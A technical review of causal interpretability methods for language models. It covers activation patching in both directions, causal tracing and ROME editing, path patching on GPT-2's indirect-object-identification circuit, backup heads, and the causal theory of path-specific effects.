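For heads, the direct and indirect effects nearly summed to the total, both for the strongest heads individually and for all heads together. The sum of the heads' separate indirect effects was also within 11.3% of their joint effect in every GPT-2 model tested. Vig and colleagues call the decomposition surprising in such a nonlinear network. They show that it follows if changing a head's weights has the same effect whichever prompt the model is reading, meaning the total and pure indirect effects are equal. Across all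 heads and Winobias examples, a line fitted to the two effects had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variance. The interaction was therefore small on average, for reasons covered in a later section.

By contrast, the separate effects of neurons in GPT-2 small summed to 4.0, far below their joint effect of 112.3, and Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another. Some of this gap could arise because the outcome is a ratio. Suppose 100 neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.05, regardless of the others. Each has an effect of 0.05, and these sum to 5, but together they multiply the ratio by about 131.5, an effect of 130.5. The logarithm of the ratio is the logit difference, and on that scale the same 100 contributions add with no interaction.

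### Compensation without interaction

A later component can cancel an earlier one even when there is no interaction. Finding that direct and indirect effects sum to the total rules out only interaction, so it does not justify reading a head's indirect effect as its share of the bias or patching in one direction only.

The toy network from the previous section shows this if we let B go below zero:

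P = 4x

B = 3x − P

Y = P + B = 3x.

The total effect of the prompt is now 3. Noising or denoising P does not change the output, because B changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The prompt's direct effect around P is 3 and its indirect effect through P is 0, so the decomposition is exact. Yet P writes 4 to the output on the clean prompt, and setting P to 0 while freezing B at its clean value of −1 lowers the output from 3 to −1.

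The gender bias experiments did not include such a run. A head with a small indirect effect might contribute little, or it might contribute a lot and have later layers cancel its contribution. The effects can sum correctly in both cases.

### Restoring one state at a time

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with random noise instead of a second prompt. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise three times as large as the usual spread of embeddings to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". They then repeated the noisy run but reset one hidden state (the residual stream at one token and one layer) to its value from the run without noise.

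This is denoising, so the rise in the probability of "Seattle" is a pure indirect effect. Over 1,000 facts that the model recalled correctly, noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Meng and colleagues report this total effect as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, raised the average by 8.7 points.

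They then restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. They therefore hypothesized that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

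The residual stream is a running sum, so the states in layers 15 and 16 contain mostly the same information, and restoring either one brings back much of the same effect. The 8.7 points therefore can't be treated as one state's share of a total, with other states accounting for the rest. Causal tracing also has no noising run to test whether the intact model depends on a state. Meng and colleagues set direct effects aside as "noisy and uninformative".

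The size of the MLP peak also depends on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", and the peak around layer 16 no longer stood out. The peak was two to five times as high when they used noise instead. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it does not normally reach, but they do not call the original result an illusion.

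The location has held up better. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words rather than predict the next one. They used noise too, and found the same early-to-middle MLP site in all four models. Ablating MLPs pointed to the same region.

### Holding the MLPs at their corrupted values

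Restoring the clean state at layer 5, for example, gives the MLPs in later layers cleaner input, which changes their outputs. The recovered probability includes the effect of these changes. To separate out this effect, Meng and colleagues saved the MLP outputs at that token from the noisy run. They then restored the clean state again while fixing those MLPs' outputs at the saved values, which blocks every path through them.

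Let s be the restored state, M(s) the later MLP outputs at that token after the restoration, and m* their outputs in the noisy run. With Y* for the output of the noisy run, the two experiments measure

ordinary tracing: Y(s, M(s)) − Y*

severed MLPs: Y(s, m*) − Y*.

The exposure here is the restored state rather than the prompt, and the mediators are the MLPs above it. The severed run gives the natural direct effect of restoring the state, because m* comes from the same prompt with the same noise. The difference between the two lines, Y(s, M(s)) − Y(s, m*), is the part of the effect that passes through those MLPs. The direct effect still includes every route through attention and through MLPs at other tokens.

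Severing the MLPs removed the effect of states in the lowest layers but left most of the effect of states in higher layers. Severing attention produced no such pattern. This is better evidence for the hypothesis about middle-layer MLPs than the peak is. A clean early state helps mainly because later MLPs process it, and by the higher layers this processing is already done. Later components produce the effect here, whereas the backup in the toy network hides it, and ordinary tracing can't distinguish the two cases.

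The pattern holds on average, but not for every fact. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word of the name.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the severed test on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and uses it to choose which layers to edit. It picks layers 3 to 10, where severing MLPs and severing attention differ most. (Later methods freeze parts of the model to score many routes at once, and a section below describes them.)

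### Does the location of a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by rewriting facts with a method called ROME. It treats one weight matrix in an MLP as a memory that maps a vector for the subject to a vector for facts about it. ROME searches for an output vector that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle, and then alters the matrix so that the subject produces that vector. Edits generalized best at the subject's last token and in middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took the match between these results and causal tracing as confirmation of their hypothesis.

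Earlier work had compared averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts edit success for individual facts. They used 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and how well ROME could make the model give a false answer by editing those layers. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts traced to layers outside the range that editing methods usually change, yet edits inside that range still worked.

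This is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other measures of success, a second model and methods based on fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues also made the editing task resemble tracing by training the model to give the true answer to a prompt with a noisy subject. Tracing then explained about 3% more of the variance than layer choice did, and it never added more than 3.2% across all their tasks and methods.

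The two procedures estimate different things. In the notation used so far, with a for the clean prompt and a' for the noisy one:

tracing: Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')

editing: Y(a, m) − Y(a), with m chosen to produce a new answer.

Tracing inserts a value that the model computed, while an editor can insert any value, including one that the component would never produce. In the original toy network, patching B between the prompts has no effect, but an editor who makes B output −4 on the clean prompt erases the whole answer. An edit can therefore work at any component whose value can strongly affect the output, even if that component carries none of the existing information.

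The objection therefore doesn't undermine tracing as an estimate of a pure indirect effect. Hase and colleagues say this too, and they credit tracing with revealing the role of the subject's last token. They refute the inference that a large tracing effect indicates a good place to edit. They also weaken the reverse inference, that a successful edit confirms where the model stores something.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested that reverse step on truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads. They located 16 heads by probing, which means training a simple classifier to read truthfulness from each head's output. Their experiment therefore tests editing as evidence for localization, not causal tracing. With a standard steering method, editing these heads worked far better than editing random ones, but with optimized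 edits, random heads worked just as well. When they edited 24 randomly drawn heads one at a time, five of the edits were each as effective as fine-tuning the whole model, though none of those five heads had scored well on the probe.

### Follow-ups since 2024

Researchers still use tracing to choose layers, as *Moir* (2026) does for six models. The measured gains are modest. In a multimodal version of Gemma 3, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports 95.22% reliability with traced layers and 94.77% with the last three layers. It also reports a larger gain, from 70.90 to 75.01, on a finer test of generalization.

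Such small gains may be partly because the best layer varies little from fact to fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) finds that a single fixed layer edits nearly as well as the best layer chosen separately for each fact, which is consistent with layer choice being the dominant factor in GPT-J. Traced locations vary more. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), three wordings of the fact about the Eiffel Tower's location traced to layers 12, 16 and 20. Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing partly overlap with the traced site, and they chose their layers by testing them.

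*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) defends localization but argues against using tracing to do it. It distinguishes components that look up a fact from later ones that extract the answer, and argues that tracing favours the later ones because they have large effects on the logits. Edits to the lookup components are more robust than edits to these later ones. On this account, location does inform editing if the researcher has identified what each component does.

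Results also differ between models. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), confining edits of language-model agents to causally located layers helped on a Qwen model but hurt on a Gemma model. The paper's rules for predicting whether this would help or hurt failed on another model. Trying a weak version of the intervention seems more reliable, since in *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) the effect of a weak intervention predicted the effects of stronger ones far better than location did.

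Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) connect the dispute to compensation in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. They studied wrong plus and minus signs in the mathematics of five models on two tasks. In every case, 70% to 100% of the errors peaked in the last quarter of the layers. Subtracting a "minus" direction there flipped between 4% and 93% of the wrong minus signs. Phi-4 had the most sharply located errors and the lowest flip rates, about 4% on both tasks.

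Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap partly to redundancy and self-repair. On one of the tasks, Phi-4 typically favoured the wrong sign by 17.8 logits. They took the 15 MLP layers with the most credit under direct logit attribution and replaced each layer's output with its average, but this reduced the lead by only 1.34 logits. Compensation by other components could explain this mismatch between the layers' direct contributions and the total effect of ablating them, but so could averages that still favour a minus sign. Only a run with the other components frozen could separate the two explanations.

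## Indirect object identification: path patching and backup heads

A researcher who freezes other components during an ablation has to decide which ones stay fixed and which may respond. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced a procedure for this, called path patching, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They used it to study how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and found three attention heads that contribute strongly to the answer, "Mary". When they ablated all three at once, the model performed almost as well as before.

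### The task and the circuit

In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to predict the name of the person who receives the drink, which has occurred only once. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Their comparison prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, for example "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name repeats in these prompts, so they don't show which person is the recipient.

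An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position up to and including that one. The better a position's key matches the query, the more the head attends to that position and copies its value vector. Earlier heads can therefore influence a later one through its queries, keys or values.

The circuit, meaning the subset of components that carries out the task, has 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 stands for head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

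| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", just after the first "John" | Record that the preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attending to the first | Signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attending to "went" | Give the same signal, using the previous-token heads' record |
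| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", attending to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attending to "Mary" | Raise the score of the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", attending to "Mary" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | At the final "to" | Contribute to the answer when the name movers are gone |

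The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues patched these heads with their outputs on altered prompts. Replacing the repeated name with a random one lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing the position signal instead lowered it to −0.99, so the wrong name got the higher logit. They used ordinary activation patching, which lets all later heads respond, because the later name movers depend on the earlier ones.

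The negative name movers lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the prediction less confident to avoid a large loss when the model is wrong. A later section covers another explanation, copy suppression. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium, but the negative head there attends to the second "John" and lowers the score of "John", the wrong answer. This head contributed more to the logit difference than any other head patched in the paper.

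### Path patching, pass by pass

Path patching measures how one component, the sender, influences another, the receiver. In this study the sender is an attention head. The receiver is either the queries, keys or values of some later heads or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. The procedure takes four forward passes:

1. Run the comparison prompt and save the output of every component.
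2. Run the original prompt and save the output of every component.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from pass 1. Freeze all other heads at their outputs from pass 2, let the MLPs and normalization recompute, and record the value that the receiver would now take.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the receiver set to the recorded value. Let everything after it recompute, and compare the logit difference with that of the ordinary run.

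Without the freezing in pass 3, the new output would enter the residual stream and change every later head, and those heads could change the receiver.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Patching the paths from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 to the final residual stream caused large drops in the logit difference, while patching those from 10.7 and 11.10 caused large increases. They called the first group name movers and the second negative name movers. To check that the name movers copy names in general, they computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

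They then made the name movers' queries the receiver, which revealed the S-inhibition heads. Using the S-inhibition heads' values as the receiver revealed the duplicate-token and induction heads, and using the induction heads' keys revealed the previous-token heads.

When the receiver is in the middle of the network, path patching isolates only the route from the sender to the receiver. Patching an S-inhibition head into the name movers' queries changes what the name movers write, and in pass 4 all later components can respond to that change, so the result includes any compensation after the name movers. A small effect could mean that the S-inhibition head barely influences the name movers, or that later heads make up for the change.

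### Which direct effect this is

With the final stream as the receiver, path patching measures a natural direct effect. Treat the sender's output as the exposure, with c its value on the original prompt and c' its value on the comparison prompt. If H(c) stands for the later heads' outputs in the ordinary run, the change in the logit difference is

Y(c', H(c)) − Y(c, H(c)).

The effect is natural rather than controlled because each prompt supplies its own frozen values.

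The formula leaves out the MLPs, which stay free. Writing N for their outputs, the full expression is

Y(c', H(c), N(c', H(c))) − Y(c, H(c), N(c, H(c))).

This direct effect excludes routes through other heads but includes routes from the sender through MLPs to the output. An MLP that cancels part of a head's contribution therefore also reduces the head's measured direct effect.

A variant of the earlier toy network shows the difference. The primary head P outputs 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the comparison prompt. On the original prompt, a backup head B outputs max(0, 3 − P), and we add an MLP with output N = −P/4 that erases a quarter of what P writes. The ordinary output is 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. Now we set P to 0:

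| What stays frozen | P | B | N | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and N | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| B only, as in path patching | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The change of −4 is the negative of the head's own contribution, which direct logit attribution would also measure. Path patching gives −3 because it lets the MLP's output change, and ordinary patching gives 0. Reports of a head's "direct effect" therefore need to specify which later components were frozen.

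Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads because only heads move information between positions, and they studied the MLPs only briefly. Ablating the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any other single MLP layer had little effect, but ablating all of them after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The later MLPs therefore matter jointly, although each looks dispensable when ablated alone. They may compensate for one another, or the model may tolerate small losses but not large ones.

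### Removing the name movers

Most groups in the circuit contain several heads with similar functions. To check for more name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they had found. They replaced each head's output with its average over comparison prompts from the same template, which keeps information about grammar but not about the names. Averaging over the original prompts would have kept the useful information that a name is repeated.

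Path patching had shown that each of the three heads has a large direct effect, but their joint total effect was small. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other components made up for almost all of the loss.

To find the backup heads, Wang and colleagues repeated path patching to the output with the name movers ablated. Several heads that had contributed slightly to the right answer were now the main contributors. Part of the compensation also came from the negative name movers, which now opposed the right answer less. The direct effect of one of them, head 10.7, became positive.

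"Interpretability in the Wild" defines the backup name movers as the heads that belonged to no other group and had a direct effect above 2% after the ablation, a cutoff it calls arbitrary. Eight heads qualified. Only four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers in the intact model. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 favours the wrong name, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score.

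The 2% cutoff applies to a head's effect after the ablation, not to the change in that effect, so a head that contributed 3% both before and after would count as a backup without compensating for anything. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the change by noising each head in the intact model and again with the name movers ablated. Head 10.2 added 0.05 to the logit difference before the ablation and 0.31 after it, while head 11.2 lowered the logit difference by 0.36 before and raised it by 0.24 after. The effects of 10.6 and 11.9 grew by 0.10 and 0.07. But the effects of three of the four heads that most resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) changed by at most 0.02.

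By this measure, those three heads are not backups in the sense used here, because they don't matter more once the name movers are gone. However, noising measures total effects and Wang and colleagues measured direct ones. A head's direct contribution could have grown while later heads offset the growth. (The next section covers what the interaction values of these heads reveal.)

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns to work without them. They did not test this, and they said it was unclear why or how the backup heads compensate.

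### Completeness

Backups cause problems for faithfulness, the usual test of a circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when every head outside circuit C is ablated, and let M be the whole model. The circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M). For the 26-head circuit, the gap was 0.46, and the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit can pass this test without its backups, since they contribute little while the primary heads are working. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

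|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where C \ K is the circuit without K and M \ K is the model without K. In other words, losing the same heads should have the same consequences for the circuit and for the whole model.

In the original toy network, a circuit containing only P is perfectly faithful, because the output is 4 with or without B. If K is P, removing K leaves the circuit empty, and its output is 0. The full network without P still outputs 3, because B responds, so the incompleteness score is 3. Components outside the circuit can respond to the loss of K in F(M \ K), but they stay ablated in F(C \ K). A large score can therefore indicate that something outside the circuit compensates.

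The 26 heads have too many subsets to test every one, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and the scores were small. They then built subsets greedily, at each step adding the head from a random sample that changed the circuit's performance most. Some of these subsets scored as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The high-scoring subsets mixed heads from different groups, and Wang and colleagues could not work out from them what the circuit was missing.

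A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit, but removing random subsets or whole groups of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. The backups therefore explain some of what the smaller circuit lacks, but both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search, the hardest version of the test.

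Wang and colleagues also required that every head in the circuit matter once some set of other heads is removed. This criterion, called minimality, allows the circuit to include backup heads that have no visible effect while it is intact. The effects can be tiny. Removing head 9.0 lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the other name-moving heads and the negative heads had been removed.

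In *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) describe a similar limit of their own measure, which tests whether a chosen set of paths is enough to explain the output. If a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical components, any set that contains a majority explains it fully, and the other components look unnecessary. They also note that faithfulness compares averages, so a circuit can score well if its errors on different prompts cancel out.

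### Path-specific effects and the recanting witness

Path patching measures a path-specific effect, which is the effect of an exposure along chosen paths only. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the conditions under which experiments can reveal such an effect in studies of people.

Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients may take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took the same antibiotics they would have taken without it. We have to block AZT's effect on survival through antibiotics and keep all its other effects.

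Pneumonia makes this impossible. It affects survival directly, a route we want to keep, and also by leading patients to take antibiotics, the route we want to block. For the first route we need to know whether a patient gets pneumonia with AZT, and for the second whether the same patient gets it without AZT. Avin and colleagues call a variable in this position a recanting witness.

To prove that experiments cannot identify an effect with a recanting witness, they construct two models that give the same results in every possible experiment but differ in that effect. We can adapt their proof to AZT with two populations, each split into three equal groups. The table shows who gets pneumonia.

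| Group | Population 1, no AZT | Population 1, AZT | Population 2, no AZT | Population 2, AZT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | No | Yes | No | No |
| Second third | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Last third | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

We assume that everyone with pneumonia normally takes antibiotics, that patients die only if they have pneumonia and don't take antibiotics, and that AZT has no other effect on survival. In both populations, one third of patients get pneumonia without AZT and two thirds get it with AZT. A trial that also assigns or withholds antibiotics gives the same death rates in both. But if patients received AZT and took antibiotics only if they would have taken them without AZT, two thirds of the first population would die and only one third of the second. To predict this, we would need to know how many patients would get pneumonia both with and without AZT, which we can't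 observe in any trial.

This obstacle is more serious than the one natural effects face. Pearl's independence assumption, described earlier, is enough to identify a natural direct effect, but Avin and colleagues show that a path-specific effect with a recanting witness remains unidentifiable even if every variable's unobserved causes are independent of the others'. Without a recanting witness, the same assumption makes the effect identifiable. In the painkiller example, headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so blocking that route leaves no other. In linear models, the effect can be identified even with a recanting witness.

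The problem also arises in ordinary cases. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) considers an exposure with two mediators, L and M, where L affects both M and the outcome. To separate the effect through M from everything else, a researcher needs L to behave in two ways at once, which makes L a recanting witness. Robins and colleagues developed a theory of mediation that avoids cross-world counterfactuals so that future trials can test its claims. They prove that it is closely related to the older approach except when there is a recanting witness.

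### Evaluating a component twice

Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that every mediator in a transformer has a recanting witness because of the residual stream. For instance, the stream just before name mover 9.9 feeds that head and also carries the same information around it. Measuring the effect through 9.9 alone therefore requires taking the head's input from one prompt and the values on the route around it from another.

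In a network, the researcher can do exactly this by evaluating the same component twice with different inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make the copies explicit. Take a network with two layer functions, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the residual stream:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x occurs four times, once for each path to the output. Giving each occurrence its own label turns the network into

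f₁(f₀(x₁) + x₂) + f₀(x₃) + x₄.

To test whether f₁ uses what f₀ wrote, a researcher sets x₁ to the comparison prompt and leaves the other three inputs at the original prompt. The component f₀ then runs on both prompts in the same calculation. Its output on the comparison prompt goes to f₁, and its output on the original prompt goes straight to the final sum. For a patient, this would mean having pneumonia as it would occur with AZT and, at the same time, as it would occur without it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the result is exactly Pearl's path-specific effect for a deterministic system.

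The researcher still has to choose which paths to measure, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Two paths can also cancel each other. In the example above, if f₀(x) is close to −x, changing x₃ or x₄ alone alters the output, but changing both together has almost no effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same comparison prompt for all the paths they consider unimportant, so paths that cancel count as unimportant together, although a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that both matter.

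They applied the method to the standard account of induction in a two-layer model without MLPs, in which a previous-token head supplies the induction heads' keys, and the token embeddings supply their queries and values directly. On a scale where 0% is no better than ignoring the induction heads and 100% matches the model's loss on every token, the account scored 28.2%. Adding more paths, including some for repeated words that do not follow the induction pattern, raised the score to 73.5%. A researcher can therefore identify the right heads and still miss much of how they work together.

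When a test changes one connection between two components, the second component's new output can spread through the rest of the network, so the test does not isolate a single path. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) instead follows one route from input to output. At each component on the route, it computes how much that component's output would change if only the previous step changed, and passes on just that difference. On the IOI task, the method recovered 97.5% of the components in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, but only 47.6% of the connections.

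In the original toy network, this method would separate P's contribution from B's compensation. Removing the path from the input through P to the output changes the output by −4, and removing the path through P and then B changes it by +3. These add up to −1, the total effect of ablating P. But removing the path from the input straight to B has no effect, because B is already 0 while P is working. The method would therefore give that path a score of zero, even though B needs it to replace P.

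## The same circuit patched in two directions

Path patching measures a name mover's contribution by freezing the heads that might respond to its removal. Researchers can also detect compensation by comparing noising with denoising. When noising removes a name mover from a clean run, later heads can make up for the loss, but denoising adds the head's clean output to a corrupted run, so there is no loss to make up for. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small in a paper released in June 2026 and revised in November. They used 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, in which the corrupted prompt keeps the clean prompt's template but has unrelated names throughout.

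### The decomposition from four runs

Consider the residual stream just after a component has written to it. The stream is the sum of the component's output, h, and everything that reached the same point around the component, r (its bypass). Later parts of the network take only this sum as input, so the model's output is some function Φ(r, h). With primes for values on the corrupted prompt, there are four possible runs:

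| | Component clean | Component corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass clean | Φ(r, h) = Y(a), the clean run | Φ(r, h') = Y(a, M(a')), noising |
| Bypass corrupted | Φ(r', h) = Y(a', M(a)), denoising | Φ(r', h') = Y(a'), the corrupted run |

The noising effect is the difference between the two cells in the top row, and the denoising effect is the difference between the two in the bottom row. Subtracting one from the other gives

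[Φ(r, h) − Φ(r, h')] − [Φ(r', h) − Φ(r', h')] = Φ(r, h) − Φ(r', h) − Φ(r, h') + Φ(r', h').

The right-hand side is the interaction, which was −3 for P in the toy network. Therefore

total indirect effect = pure indirect effect + interaction.

This holds for any function Φ, so it needs no assumption about the model. The component and its bypass jointly produce the interaction, but the component's measured effect includes all of it under noising and none of it under denoising.

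### When the interaction vanishes

Let Ψ be the function from the stream to the output, z the stream on the corrupted prompt, and δ_M and δ_B the amounts by which the component and its bypass change between the prompts. The interaction is then

Ψ(z + δ_M + δ_B) − Ψ(z + δ_M) − Ψ(z + δ_B) + Ψ(z).

Vaidyanathan and colleagues expand each term in a Taylor series around z. The constant terms cancel, and so do the first-order terms, because each change appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Of the second-order terms, only the product of the two changes survives:

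interaction ≈ δ_Mᵀ H δ_B.

H is the Hessian of Ψ at z, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how Ψ curves there. For example, if the stream were a single number and Ψ(z) = z², H would be 2 and the interaction would be exactly 2δ_Mδ_B.

The product is zero if the component or its bypass does not change between the prompts. It is also zero if Ψ is locally linear, or if Ψ curves only in directions that the two changes do not share. The formula ignores third-order and higher terms, so it is reliable only for small changes. It also requires a smooth function. GPT-2 computes one, but the toy network consists of linear pieces joined at a kink, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, even though its interaction is −3.

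The interaction is small when the prompts are nearly identical, because both changes are small. Halving both changes cuts the interaction to a quarter, but the pure indirect effect only to about half. This may explain why the total and pure indirect effects of heads almost matched in the gender bias study, where the prompts differed by a single pronoun.

Some prompt pairs also have an average interaction of zero regardless of curvature. Zhang and Nanda corrupted IOI prompts by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. If we swap the clean and corrupted prompts of such a pair, noising becomes denoising and the logit difference changes sign. Noising a component in one order then gives the same number as denoising it in the other. The average noising and denoising effects therefore match in any data set that contains both orders equally often, even if the component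 interacts strongly with the rest of the network on every pair. A near-zero average interaction on symmetric prompts is thus weak evidence that a component works independently.

Compiled models have little interaction for a different reason. Tracr translates short, human-written algorithms into transformer weights, giving researchers test models whose workings they already know. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no interaction in 99 of 129 cases. Tracr stores each variable in its own directions of the stream, so the changes in a component and in its bypass often don't enter the same nonlinear step. A patching method can therefore perform well on these models without having to handle the interactions found in trained ones.

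The correlation between the noising and denoising rankings varies widely in trained models. It was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where a typical pair changes a singular subject to a plural one. It was 0.509 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 small, and only 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium, where a head's rank in one direction barely predicts its rank in the other.

### What each ranking misses

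Patching the clean output of head 9.9, the strongest name mover, into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, which is the head's pure indirect effect. Patching its corrupted output into the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. The interaction is therefore 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281, which cancels almost nine tenths of the pure indirect effect.

| Head | Group | Denoising | Interaction | Noising | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
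|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup | +0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 | 63 | 5 |
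| 4.11 | Previous-token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

The effect of head 9.6 even changes sign between the two directions. Adding its clean output to a corrupted run favours "Mary", and so does removing that output from a clean run. Someone who ran only the second experiment (noising) would conclude that this name mover harms the task.

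Noising underrates the name movers and several backups. Seven of the eight backups are among the top 26 heads by denoising, but only four are by noising. Denoising misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are in the top 26 by noising, but only head 5.5 is by denoising. The top 26 by noising include 19 of the circuit's 26 heads, compared with 14 by denoising. Both rankings keep the sign of the effect, so they put the negative name movers last. A ranking by absolute size would find them.

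Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that helps explain why denoising misses the early heads. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already contains the result of all the earlier steps, while the head's clean output doesn't help without the word "Peace". Similarly, the name movers' clean output already favours "Mary", so inserting it is enough to raise that name's score.

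By contrast, the S-inhibition heads only signal which name the name movers should avoid. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the name movers have no "Mary" to copy even when they receive this signal. If this explanation is right, denoising should detect the S-inhibition heads when both names are present. Zhang and Nanda's symmetric prompts contain both names, and denoising on them detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers, counting a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Changing the corrupted prompt can therefore alter the results as much as changing the direction of patching.

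The values above are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across these pairs is larger than its average. The averages are precise with this many pairs, but they do not predict what a head does on a particular prompt.

### A circuit that matters more than the whole model

Noising can also make a circuit look too important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 26 circuit heads together lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 of the model's attention heads, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68. The measured effect of ablating the circuit was therefore 29% larger than that of ablating every head.

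This happens because the other 118 heads push towards the wrong name once the circuit is gone. Leaving them in place lowers the logit difference by 4.75 − 3.68 = 1.07 compared with removing every head. This may be because "John" occurs twice in the prompt, and without the S-inhibition heads, the remaining heads are steered away from it less. Their response therefore increases the measured effect of the ablation, whereas backup heads reduce it.

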